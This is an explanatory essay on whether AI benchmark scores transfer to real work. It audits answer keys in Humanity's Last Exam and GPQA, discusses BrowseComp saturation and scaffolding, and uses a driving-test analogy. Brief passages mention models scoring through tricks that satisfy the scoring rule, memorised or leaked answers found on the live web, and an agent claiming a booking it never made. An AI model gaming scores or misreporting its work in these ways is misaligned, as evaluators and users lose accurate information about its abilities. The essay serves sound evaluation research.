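# Whether benchmark gains on agentic and expert-level question sets transfer to real-world task performance

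## What it means for a benchmark gain to carry over to work

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to compare AI models. Some resemble exams, such as Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. Others, such as BrowseComp, require a model to find obscure facts on the web. Scores can rise quickly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, found that the leading models gained 30 percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam in a single year.

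Many people take a higher benchmark score to mean a more useful model, and developers encourage this in their announcements. In *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch post for its September 2026 model, OpenAI reported "significant efficiency gains in real knowledge-work tasks". The figures came from OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer use. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 65.7% on it and needed about 75 minutes for each task, while the new model scored 72.6% and needed only about 40. Whether these are also gains in knowledge work depends on how the benchmark's tasks relate to that work, and Stanford HAI cautions that strong scores do not always translate into real-world utility.

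An item is one question or task in a benchmark. Each item in GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, has four possible answers, one of which the answer key marks as correct. Each item in SWE-bench Verified is a reported problem in a real open-source program. The model has to change the code to fix the problem, and automated tests check whether the change works.

Repairing code requires an agent, which is a model that uses tools such as a browser or a terminal in a loop until it finishes or stops. The AI developer Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent, where the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database, even if the agent ends its run with a message confirming the booking.

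An agent runs inside a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions. Claude Code, which lets a model read files and run commands on a programmer's computer, is one example. According to *Why benchmarking is hard*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, switching the scaffold alone changes GPT-5's result on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, by up to 15%. Scaffolding is one part of elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's best performance through scaffold, prompt, time and computing power. The developer MiniMax, for example, reported a difference of 23 percentage points on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, between its own programming interface and the standard one. A score therefore describes a model together with a scaffold and a certain amount of effort. A company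 that buys the model and runs it in different software is using a system that may never have been tested on the benchmark.

### Rank, level and change

A benchmark gain transfers when it carries over to better performance on real work. People use "transfer" for three claims of very different strength, and they often shift from one to another. The *rank* claim is that the model with the better score is also better at work. The *level* claim is that a model that scores 90% can do 90% of the work. The *change* claim is that a gain of ten points on the benchmark brings a corresponding gain at work.

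Suppose an insurer tests three models on single questions about its policies, and model A answers 70% correctly, B 80% and C 90%. The models' actual work is settling claims, each of which requires five such answers to be correct. If errors are independent, A settles 17% of claims correctly (0.7 to the fifth power), B 33% and C 59%. The models' ranking carries over to the work, but their level of performance does not, since C gets about four claims in ten wrong. The size of the gains also changes. The 10-point benchmark gain from A to B becomes 16 points at work, and the equal gain from B to C becomes 26, so a benchmark can understate gains as well as exaggerate them.

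If every model's benchmark score matched its performance on real work (level), gains in score would also match gains in performance (change), and models would rank in the same order on both (rank). Matching ranks do not imply that levels or changes match. If every model performed 24 points below its score on real work, changes would still match but levels would not.

The figure of 24 points comes from *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR had four maintainers, the people who decide which code enters a project, review 296 AI-written changes to three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, without telling them whether a person or a model had written each one. The maintainers also reviewed human-written changes that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. After METR corrected for this,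 the acceptance rate for the AI-written changes was still about 24 points below the score from the automated tests.

The evidence about change is weaker. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated score (standard error 5.5), but the difference shrank to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1) when METR kept only models that led the field at their release. METR does not dispute the models' ranking. It also notes that the agents had a single attempt and, unlike a human programmer, no chance to respond to a reviewer, so better elicitation might close part of the gap.

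In other studies, models' rankings have carried over better than their scores. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) describe what happened when other researchers used the original method to rebuild ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising what a photograph shows. Models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new photographs but kept their order. This doesn't show whether rankings carry over to work. *RehearsalBench* (2026), a test of how well models forecast what happens when a company changes something, comes closer because it includes a comparison with real changes. Across 12 models, the rank correlation between benchmark results and forecasts of real changes was 0.92, where 1 would mean an identical order. The benchmark picked out the better forecaster in 89% of pairs. LMArena, a popular general leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two answers, did so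 in 60% of the pairs it covered, and a ranking by price did so in 67%.

The correlation is based on only twelve models, however, and its 95% interval runs from 0.50 to 0.92. The model that ranked second on the benchmark ranked fifth on real changes, where several scores were close. Rankings based on close scores can easily change. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite a contest to predict teenagers' school grades in which redrawing the evaluation sample changed the winner more than half the time.

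### Kinds of validity

Psychologists studied what can be concluded from a test score long before AI researchers did, and AI researchers have borrowed their vocabulary. On the most common view, validity is a property of a claim based on a score, not of the test itself. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025) gives the example of a model that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its score gives much more support to the claim that it can also do linear algebra exercises from a textbook than to the claim that it reasons about mathematics at an expert's level.

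Four kinds of validity bear on transfer. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. *Content validity* is the degree to which the items represent all the important aspects of that ability. A benchmark that reuses a calculator-free mathematics exam has weaker content validity because the examiners chose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so it may miss errors that models make with harder numbers. *Ecological validity* is the relevance of the test to real-world settings. Shopping tasks collected from real people have more of it than a quiz about a fictional conversation. *Predictive validity* is the degree to which a score forecasts performance outside the test. Only data from outside the test can establish it, because a benchmark's resemblance to the job is neither necessary nor sufficient for good forecasts.

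In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how much attention benchmark makers pay to these issues. They used a keyword search to narrow 46,114 articles, published from 2018 to 2024 in the proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, screened these down to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers read those and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark for language models or substantially modified an old one. For each benchmark, the reviewers answered a fixed set of questions about the ability it was meant to measure, the tasks, the scoring and the claims its makers drew from the results.

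Most of the articles (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions concerned concepts whose meaning researchers dispute, such as harmlessness. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, while 40.7% used at least some tasks constructed for the benchmark. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and the lack of these in the rest weakens even claims about rank. About half (53.4%) offered evidence of construct validity. Comparison with a more realistic setting, the measure most relevant to transfer, appeared in 31.2%.

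These percentages need some caution. Two reviewers coded each article in a sample of 46, and their agreement was moderate (a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review leaves out benchmarks that industry labs released without peer review, and it stops at 2024, before Humanity's Last Exam and BrowseComp. A missing comparison means only that a benchmark's makers did not report having checked how well it forecasts, not that it forecasts badly. Bean and colleagues work through one benchmark at length, GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They judge it generally valid as a measure of grade-school mathematics, though they think models' earlier exposure to its questions has probably helped to push scores up over time. They fault its makers for not analysing models' errors, and ask for more clarity where the interpretation stretches from mathematics problems to logical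 reasoning.

### Five premises

Anyone who concludes from a higher score that a model will bring better results at work is relying on five premises:

1. *Sound marking*: a higher score means that the model truly answered more items.
2. *Coverage*: the items sample the ability that the benchmark's makers claim to measure.
3. *Earned scores*: the answers come from that ability, and not from a memory of the answer key or a trick that satisfies the scoring rule.
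4. *Shared ability*: the ability goes with ability at whole, multi-step work tasks.
5. *Use*: better output from the model gives better results for those who use it.

A benchmark needs sound marking, coverage and earned scores to have construct validity. These three conditions concern the test itself, while shared ability and use concern how the test relates to real work, which is a matter of predictive validity.

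The idea of splitting the inference into steps comes from the educational measurement theorist Michael Kane, who treats the interpretation of a test score as a series of inferences that each need their own support. Freiesleben and Zezulka adapt Kane's scheme to machine learning. Their steps go from the test items to new items of the same kind, then to other benchmarks, to the task in general, and eventually to a decision. They compare the steps to the spans of a bridge, since one failed step can undermine the whole inference even if the others hold.

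Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, warns that premises supported by separate studies do not necessarily combine into a sound argument. One study may show that a model answers questions well about legal texts it is given. Another may show that a law firm gets good memos when lawyers review an AI tool's drafts. Both findings can be correct without the first giving any reason to expect the second, because the system, the task and the outcome all differ. Such inferences have failed in practice. Vendors of legal research tools advertised their products as free of hallucinations, meaning fabricated or false content, because of how they had built them. A later evaluation by Magesh and colleagues, which Reynolds cites, found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries.

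A score can still be useful when a premise fails. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) applies Kane's steps to a capability scale that combines many benchmarks. The scale failed the scoring step. Six of the nine linking benchmarks that could be tested behaved differently for models of different release years, which is consistent with contamination (a model's access to a benchmark's answers) but does not prove it. The scale still passed the extrapolation step, since it tracked two criteria from outside the tests. How useful a flawed score remains depends largely on whether the fault affects all models alike. Wrong entries in an answer key lower every good model's score, but may leave the models' ranking unchanged. Memorised answers are more likely to distort the ranking, because some models may have seen the answers and others not.

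### The driving test as a trial case

British learner drivers sit a theory test and then a road test, which makes them a familiar case for testing the premises. The theory test corresponds to the benchmark, the road test to a whole work task, and later crashes to the results in use. The government's page *Pass mark and test result* lists the current pass mark for cars as 43 of 50 on multiple-choice questions and 44 of 75 on hazard perception, in which candidates watch video clips and respond to developing dangers. It is reasonable to hope that theory scores predict rank, meaning that people who know the rules generally drive better than people who do not. It would be absurd to read the scores as a level, since 43 out of 50 does not mean that a candidate can do 86% of driving.

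The driving theory test is easy to mark correctly because it is multiple choice with a fixed answer key. Whether it covers enough depends on what the examiners claim it measures, since its questions can sample knowledge of the rules but not steering. Its weakness was that candidates could get scores they hadn't earned. Until January 2012 the authorities published every question in the test, according to the press release *Better testing for better drivers*, so a candidate could simply memorise the correct options. They then stopped publishing the questions to prevent rote learning, according to the notice *Changes to the theory test*. The format and pass marks did not change. A year later the authorities added new questions that nobody outside had seen.

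The Department for Transport's *Driving test, theory test and instructor statistics, January to March 2013* reports that the theory pass rate fell to 52.3% after new questions came in, 7.2 points below the same months of 2012. The road-test pass rate rose 0.4 points to 47.2%. Some of the earlier theory passes had apparently relied on memory. Theory results moved by seven points with no matching movement in road-test results, which is evidence against changes in one carrying over to the other. The comparison is rough because a theory pass stays valid for two years, so some people who took the road test that winter had passed the theory test before the questions changed. The number of theory tests had also fallen by 17.5%.

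Evidence for the premise of use is surprisingly weak even for the road test. SWOV, the Dutch road safety research institute, finds no marked relation between performance in the road test and crashes. British researchers found that new drivers who had passed without a fault crashed as often in their first six months as those who had passed with minor faults. *Attempts at the practical on-road driving test*, which draws on 20,822 young drivers in New South Wales, did find a higher crash risk among those who had failed at least four times than among those who passed at the first attempt. But few people fail that often. The US National Academies' *Predicting High-Risk Drivers* reports that 97% of teenagers pass within two attempts and nearly one third of new drivers crash within a year, so passing the test can do little to distinguish the drivers who will crash from those who won't.

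The two halves of the theory test also differ in how they relate to crash risk. Tests of rule knowledge appear to have no effect on it in the studies that SWOV reviews. But Horswill, Hill and Wetton, in *Can a video-based hazard perception test used for driver licensing predict crash involvement?*, found that Queensland drivers who failed a hazard perception test were 25% more likely to have a crash while driving in the following year (95% interval 6% to 48%), after allowing for age, sex and how much they drove. The likely reason for this predictive validity is that drivers have to watch for danger on the road but don't have to recite rules.

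It is hard for road safety researchers to check whether driving test results predict crashes, because people who fail may not drive alone and so leave no crash record to compare. Researchers who study AI models can make this kind of comparison by giving the same job to models that scored well and models that scored badly.

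## Expert-level exams and how sound their answers are

The answer keys of the hardest AI exams are difficult to check, since only a few specialists may be able to tell whether an official answer is right. Two of these exams, Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA Diamond, appear in OpenAI's table of scores for GPT-6 Astra. Researchers have audited both, which makes it possible to test the premises of sound marking and coverage.

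### How the questions were written and chosen

The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI organised *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). Nearly 1,000 contributors from more than 500 institutions wrote its 2,500 questions. Most contributors were professors, researchers or graduate degree holders. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. One contributor asked how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Another asked for every closed syllable in a verse of Psalm 104, following recent research on a medieval tradition of Hebrew pronunciation. About a quarter of the questions are multiple choice. The rest need a short, exact answer, which a second AI model checks against the answer key.

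The organisers first tested each question on several leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. An exact-answer question went on to human review only if every model failed. A multiple-choice question could go on if one model answered correctly, since that model might have guessed. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed this stage. Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped contributors improve the questions, and the organisers and a second group of reviewers made the final choice. Reviewers did not have to verify the full solution if that would take more than five minutes. After the release, the organisers ran an error-reporting scheme, had students solve a sample of questions in full, and removed questions whose answers were easy to find on the web.

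GPQA is older and smaller. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) says it has 448 questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Skilled non-experts answered only 34% correctly, even with web access and an average of over half an hour per question. The Diamond set keeps only the questions that experts other than the question's writer got right and most non-experts got wrong. In a post on an NYU website, one of GPQA's creators adds that a question could also qualify if one expert answered correctly and the other made a clear mistake. The creator puts the cost at about $120,000, or roughly two hours of expert time per question.

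Human experts scored 65% on the full, unfiltered GPQA collection. GPQA Diamond is a subset made up almost entirely of questions that experts answered correctly. Leaderboards often compare models' Diamond scores with the 65% figure, as Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* does, but a model that scores 96% on Diamond has not beaten experts by 31 points.

### Why filtering by failure collects wrong keys

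If a contributor submits a question with a wrong answer in the key, a model that solves the problem correctly is marked wrong, and the question passes a filter meant to keep only questions that models fail. A sound question passes only if the models can't answer it. The filter therefore lets through almost every question with a wrong key but only some of the sound ones.

The effect can be large. If 3% of the 70,000 attempts (2,100 questions) had wrong keys and all of those passed the screening by models, they would make up 16% of the 13,000 questions that went to reviewers. The 3% is an assumption, and some attempts may have been new versions of an earlier question, but the calculation shows that the share of wrong keys could be this high even if contributors were careful. Better models would raise that share. If the models had failed only half as many of the sound questions, the same 2,100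 wrong keys would have made up 28% of the questions sent to reviewers.

GPQA's filter worked in the opposite direction. A question with a wrong official answer could get into the Diamond set only if other experts made the same mistake as the question's writer, or reached the writer's answer for a bad reason.

Researchers can also use this link between failure and wrong keys to find errors. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), an evaluation of models on statistics exams, reports rechecking every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly. In a 28-question high-school exam, this turned up two wrong keys, one of which had two sampling methods in the wrong order. The other rechecked questions were hard, or relied on images or on other questions in the exam, so models' failure on a question doesn't prove that its key is wrong.

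Land and Bikel (2026) developed a more precise version in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*. Item response theory is a method from educational testing that estimates test-takers' ability and the difficulty of the questions together. They fitted two curves to the results of 114 models on each question. On the first curve, the chance of matching the answer key rises towards 100% as models get better. On the second, it falls towards zero, as happens when the key is wrong and better models increasingly find the right answer. A key is suspect if the second curve fits better. Across seven benchmarks, 95% of the 200 most suspect keys were judged wrong, although the judges were themselves strong AI models.

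Experts rechecked all 198 GPQA Diamond questions for *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection of solutions with marked errors. They disagreed with the answer key on only seven, which suggests that 3% to 4% of its answers are doubtful.

### The audits of Humanity's Last Exam

The share is several times higher in Humanity's Last Exam. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for scientific research, published an audit of the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. *About accuracy in Humanity’s Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) explains that FutureHouse used its own literature-search agent and independent experts to compare the official answers with peer-reviewed research. FutureHouse found that the research contradicted 29% of the answers, plus or minus 3.7 points, and supported about half. For about a fifth, the verdict depended on interpretation. FutureHouse then released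 a smaller, vetted set of questions, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

An answer that conflicts with the literature is not always wrong. Some contributors based questions on their own laboratory experience, which may be unpublished. In response to FutureHouse, Phan and colleagues rechecked a subset of biology, chemistry and health questions. Several experts reviewed each question, and its author could reply. Experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The figure rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's 29%, when Phan and colleagues counted every question on which even one reviewer dissented. Much of the gap between 29% and 18% therefore comes from what each team counted as an error. Authors' replies may also affect the results, since authors may know of an obscure paper that settles the matter but also have a reason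 to defend their questions. For the public exam as a whole, Phan and colleagues estimate a disagreement rate of 15.4%.

Physicists Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) reached a similar figure in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*. They closely reviewed 99 multi-step physics questions and found that 16 had an official answer that was incorrect or physically impossible. Other questions had more than one defensible answer. For example, one question about metal fatigue requires assuming a maximum number of loading cycles. The official answer is based on ten million, but one million is equally standard, and a model that uses it is marked wrong.

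The most ambitious audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), is a project by the Chinese technology company Alibaba and covers all 2,500 questions. Outside experts first reviewed each question. The team then compared the answer key with repeated attempts by several models, and in-house experts made the decision. They passed 668 questions unchanged. Two independent teams proposed repairs for the faulty ones, which led to 1,143 revised questions. The team released the remaining 689 as uncertain. One wrong key placed the cause of a complete third-nerve palsy, a paralysis of eye muscles, in the reticular formation of the brain, when the correct answer was the midbrain.

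The revised and uncertain questions make up nearly three quarters of the exam, but fewer than that have errors that affect scores. The uncertain questions may be fine, and many of the revised ones had an error only in the worked solution, which is not scored. The share with errors that do affect scores can be estimated by dividing the models' gains on the whole exam by their gains on the questions whose wording or answer changed. For most of the models, this gives about 26% of the text-only questions.

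### What wrong keys do to a score

A simple formula shows what happens to a model's score when some keys are wrong:

measured score = *a*(1 − *e*) + *g*·*e*

Here *a* is the model's true accuracy, *e* is the share of questions with wrong answer keys, and *g* is the chance that the model's answer matches a wrong key. With 18% wrong keys and no accidental matches (*e* = 0.18, *g* = 0), a model that answers 60% of questions correctly scores 49.2%, and one that answers 80% correctly scores 65.6%. The real gain of 20 points appears as 16.4 points, and a perfect model scores 82%.

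The ranking stays the same as long as *g* is the same for every model, but it can change if some models match wrong keys more often than others. For example, a model with a true accuracy of 70% that never matches a wrong key scores 57.4%, while a model with a true accuracy of 66% that matches a quarter of the wrong keys scores 58.6%.

Zhai and colleagues ran each model five times on the text-only questions, before and after the corrections. The "repaired" columns cover only questions whose wording or answer had changed. All figures are percentages.

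| Model | Whole exam, original | Whole exam, corrected | Repaired questions, original | Repaired questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 14.2 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0 | 38.2 | 14.2 | 48.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |
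| Grok 4.1 | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

Wrong answer keys distorted the models' scores considerably but had little effect on their overall ranking. After the corrections, every model gained 8 to 12 points on the full exam, and the order stayed the same except for one broken tie. On the repaired questions alone, however, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first.

The models matched some faulty answer keys. They scored between 8% and 20% on the original versions of the repaired questions, and the stronger models generally scored higher. These scores overstate *g*, because some of the questions had faulty wording but a correct official answer. They still help explain why the corrections narrowed most of the gaps between models. If *g* had been the same for every model, and the repaired questions had been as hard as the others, the gaps should have widened.

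The weaker models also did surprisingly well on the repaired questions. Grok 4.1 got 43.1% of them right, compared with 29.0% of the whole corrected exam. This fits the filtering-by-failure account, in which many of these questions were fairly ordinary and got into the exam only because their answer keys were wrong. Another possible explanation is that some of the new keys lean towards answers that models tend to give, since Zhai and colleagues used AI models to suggest and check repairs, with experts making the final decision.

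The GPQA creator who wrote the NYU post thinks that, near the top of the scale, models raise their scores by getting better at matching wrong answer keys, without any gain in ability. Many errors are predictable because question writers share common misconceptions or make obvious slips. One GPQA question on quantum computing has faulty wording and a faulty formula, yet a physicist could still work out which option its writer intended. Once a model has answered nearly all the sound questions, further gains increasingly come from guessing what the question writers meant. Contamination, where a model has seen the key during training, can also lead it to match the key's errors.

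Even when the answer key is correct, a model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues collected solutions to 79 of the physics questions from three leading models, using corrected keys where necessary. Of the 154 solutions that reached the right answer, 24 contained an error in the reasoning. Such errors matter to an engineer who plans to reuse the derivation for a different case, though they may not matter to one who needs only the final number.

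### Scores in late 2026

On GPQA Diamond, OpenAI reported 96.0% for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, 94.6% for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol and 93.7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis tested Astra independently and got 96.3% or 96.1%, depending on the effort setting. LLM Reference's *GPQA*, a page that collects published scores, lists a top result of 96.4%, apparently from Epoch AI's October run of Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Each question is worth about half a percentage point, so the scores between 96.0% and 96.4% differ by less than one question. If the seven answers in the key that experts disputed for *FindTheFlaws* are wrong, a model that matches none of them can score at most 96.5%.

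The exam is therefore saturated, meaning that top scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates models. A buyer can learn almost nothing from a further gain. Vals AI, an independent tester, says on its *GPQA Diamond* page that it no longer runs the exam on new models.

Humanity's Last Exam is not yet saturated. In OpenAI's September table, Astra scored 57.2% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%, both with tools such as web search. In early 2025, o1 scored 8.0% without tools. The comparison is loose, and Phan and colleagues warn that the first scores were low partly by design, because they had removed most of the questions those models could answer. A model that was no better overall but had different weaknesses would have scored higher than the models used for the filter. These differences are far too small to explain a rise of more than 50 points, and errors in the answer key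 would have made the rise look smaller.

Wrong answer keys are unlikely to explain the 7.8-point gap between Astra and Fable 5.1. If 15.4% of the keys are wrong, Fable 5.1 would have to match those keys about 51 percentage points more often than Astra for them alone to produce the gap. The widest difference on faulty questions among the seven models in *HLE-Verified* was 12 points. Wrong keys could more plausibly explain a gap of one or two points, which would require a difference of only 6 to 13 points in matching.

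Refusals can distort scores far more than wrong answer keys do. Claude Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, declines some science questions because of Anthropic's safeguards. When Vals AI tested it, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered those questions instead. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the two models together scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond. With refusals counted as wrong answers, the score was 55.56%. Only the lower figure describes what Fable 5 did by itself, and a laboratory that used it without the fallback would get results closer to that.

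### What an exam leaves out

Even if every answer key were correct, these exams would test only part of what experts do. Humanity's Last Exam banned open-ended questions, including those that begin with phrases like "Explain why", because software can't mark them reliably. Every question has a single known answer, usually a short one. A toxicologist judging whether a new solvent is safe has to decide which effects to look for, find or commission the data, work out whether a strange result is a discovery or a contaminated sample, and know when the evidence is good enough to stop. In an exam, the question writer has already done nearly all of this work.

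Noticing mistakes is an important part of expert work, and the exam's faulty questions could have tested it by accident. A specialist who receives a problem with contradictory figures from a client should point out the contradiction, but a model that does this on a faulty exam question gets no credit. Zhai and colleagues found that models' stated confidence rose by about 2 to 11 points after faulty wording was repaired, so the models did react to the faults to some degree, although the score doesn't reflect this.

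These omissions keep exams cheap. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* describes a recipe that most older tests followed. The tasks were text only, short and easy to grade, and human experts did them better than models. The essay calls this recipe obsolete and recommends relaxing one element at a time, for example by setting tasks that are longer or harder to grade, though such tests take more time and money to build.

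Humanity's Last Exam can be fairly defended against the charge of narrow coverage, because it claims only to measure closed-ended academic ability. Phan and colleagues say that a high score "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities". The questions cover academic subjects well, spanning more than a hundred, from classical ballet to quantum mechanics. But because the filter kept only questions that the models of the time could not answer, they are not a representative sample of what academics know. A model that scores 65% can probably answer far more than 65% of the closed-ended questions a professor might ask.

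The ability to answer expert-level exam questions still matters for real work. A toxicologist who doesn't know the facts of the field will also choose poor experiments, so a model that failed these exams would probably do scientific work poorly. But once models pass, their exam scores can stay nearly the same while their performance on other benchmarks changes a lot. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 64.6% on Terminal-Bench Science, a benchmark of scientific work at a computer terminal, up from 22.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 60.3% on LifeSciBench, a benchmark for the life sciences, up from 59.9%. The two models' scores on GPQA Diamond differed by about three questions.

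## Web-browsing benchmarks and the research they stand for

The questions in Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA contain most of what a model needs to answer them, but experts at work often have to find the information first. BrowseComp, a benchmark that OpenAI released in April 2025, tests whether an agent can do this on the live web. OpenAI lists BrowseComp under "Professional" in its table of scores for GPT-6 Astra. Whether it belongs there depends on how much of professional research consists of tracking down obscure facts.

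### Questions written backwards

Human trainers wrote all 1,266 BrowseComp questions, according to InfoQ's *OpenAI Launches BrowseComp to Benchmark AI Agents' Web Search and Deep Research* (2025). They started from a fact and worked back to a question whose answer is hard to find but easy to check.

Suppose a trainer finds the obituary of a botanist called Ilse Varga (an invented person) and chooses her name as the answer. The trainer learns from other pages that she described a new moss in 1974, fenced in a national championship as a student, and taught at a university that later merged with its neighbour. Any of these details might lead straight to her, so the trainer makes them vaguer and asks which scientist described a plant without flowers in the 1970s, once competed in a national fencing championship, and taught at a university that has since merged with another.

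Typing this into a search engine is unlikely to bring up Varga. An agent has to start from one clue, perhaps by listing everyone who named a moss in that decade, and then check the candidates against the other clues. That could take hundreds of searches. Someone who already knows the name can confirm it from three or four pages.

The trainers checked that GPT-4o, o1 and an early version of OpenAI's deep research agent all failed each question. They also ran five Google searches to make sure the answer did not appear on the first page of results, and they aimed for questions that would take most people more than ten minutes. Like the filter for Humanity's Last Exam, this one easily lets through questions with wrong answer keys. Questions written backwards from an answer may also have other correct answers. The trainer knows that Varga fits the clues but has not checked every other botanist,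 and an agent that finds a second person who fits gets no credit.

### People, models and saturation

Most people can't answer most of these questions. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a newer version of the test, asked people to try BrowseComp questions with only a search engine and to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up. They solved 30%. *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a Korean version, allowed only half an hour. Four native speakers shared 60 questions, and 44 of their attempts ended without an answer, so they got at most 16 right. GPT-5.5 got 26 right, although half the questions came from a set designed to be hard for models.

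OpenAI's Deep Research agent solved around half of BrowseComp's questions when the benchmark launched. In September 2026 OpenAI reported scores of 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra, 90.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 91.2% for the Chinese model Kimi K3.

These scores are too close to rank the models. Astra leads Sol by 14 questions, and Opus 5 leads Sol by five. Treating the questions as a sample from a larger pool of similar ones gives each score a standard error of about 0.8 points, nearly as large as the gap between Astra and Sol. Astra missed only about 110 questions, and some of those may have faulty answer keys. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows in the same OpenAI table, Astra scored 41.4% and Sol 18.1%. Strong models now score too high on BrowseComp for a gap that large to appear between them. The benchmark still separates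 weaker models, such as Beam at 76.8% and Nemotron 3 Ultra at 44.4%.

The amount of computing used to get a score also matters. Anthropic found in its own analysis that token use (roughly, how much text the agent read and wrote) explained 80% of the variation in BrowseComp performance. OpenAI's table gives each model's best score at any effort setting, and that setting may be higher than a customer wants to pay for.

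Scaffolds also make a large difference to scores. *Bathys* (2026), a report on small search agents, lists DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 83.4% on BrowseComp. The same model scored 61.4% in the *LiveBrowseComp* tests, which ran every model in the same scaffold. Unlike many commercial agents, that scaffold did not summarise or discard earlier steps to free up space in the model's working memory. The 22-point gap from the test set-up is twenty times the gap between Astra and Sol.

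### Replacing the web with a fixed library

Web pages change and search engines return different results, so two teams testing the same agent may get different scores. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by replacing the live web with 100,195 stored documents. A fixed collection also keeps out leaked answers like those Claude Opus 4.6 found on the live web.

To build the collection, Chen and colleagues gave o3 the questions and their answers and had it look for pages that supported each clue. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking whether those pages were enough to answer each question, and searched for more where they were not. This left 830 questions with complete evidence. Chen and colleagues then split each question into simpler searches and added the resulting pages, which gave an average of 76 distracting documents and about six useful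 ones per question.

Because the documents stay the same, researchers can change one part of the system at a time. GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions with an older search tool that matches keywords, and 70.1% with a newer one that matches meaning. A company's results may therefore depend heavily on the search engine it connects to a model. Raising the model's effort level also improved scores, but with diminishing returns. With the newer search tool, the small open model gpt-oss-20B scored 13.4% at low effort with about two searches per question, 29.9% at medium effort with 14, and 34.6% at high effort with 24.

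When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the supporting documents, its accuracy rose to 93.5%, compared with 14.6% when it had to search by keyword and 35.4% with the better search tool. Nearly all the difficulty of a BrowseComp question lies in finding the right pages. Even a model that is weak at searching can usually work out the answer once it has them.

A library of 100,000 documents is tiny compared with the web. When Chen and colleagues enlarged it almost a hundredfold, the accuracy of one open model, Qwen3-32B, fell from 10.4% to 7.1% with the better search tool. Researchers have since built much larger libraries, and *CORE* (2026) uses one with 553 million documents.

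### Searching or remembering

Models can answer some BrowseComp questions from memory. In the *LiveBrowseComp* study, six models without tools solved between 20% and 45% of the questions, where a question counted as solved if any of four attempts was right. *DeepStress* (2026) found that GPT-5 mini, a smaller model, answered at most 2% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions without search. As models learn more about the world, a fixed set of questions becomes easier for them even if they get no better at searching.

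*LiveBrowseComp* therefore introduces 335 new questions, each of which depends on an obscure fact published in the previous 90 days. People found them about as hard as the originals and solved 31%. All eleven models scored 14 to 36 points lower on the new questions. GPT-5.4, for example, fell from 72.1% to 43.2%. DeepSeek v3.2 rose from last place to sixth, but the same three models led both tests, and the rank correlation between the tests was still 0.74.

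Prior knowledge also helps in real research, where an expert's first guess often shortens the search. But it helps less when the subject is new, so a company that wants an agent to follow newly disclosed security flaws would learn more from scores on recent questions.

### Finding a fact and doing research

If a town council asks an analyst whether it should replace its diesel buses with electric ones, parts of the job resemble BrowseComp. The analyst has to keep going when the first searches fail, try other search terms, and combine route lengths from one source with the buses' range from another.

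Other parts of the analyst's work have no counterpart in BrowseComp. The analyst first has to work out what the council wants to know, since the cheapest fleet over five years may not be the cheapest over fifteen. The manufacturer and a town that already runs the buses may report different winter ranges, and the analyst has to decide which to trust. The analyst can't tell that the search is over by finding a single answer that fits every clue. The analyst also has to raise matters the council didn't ask about, such as whether the depot's electricity supply can charge the whole fleet.

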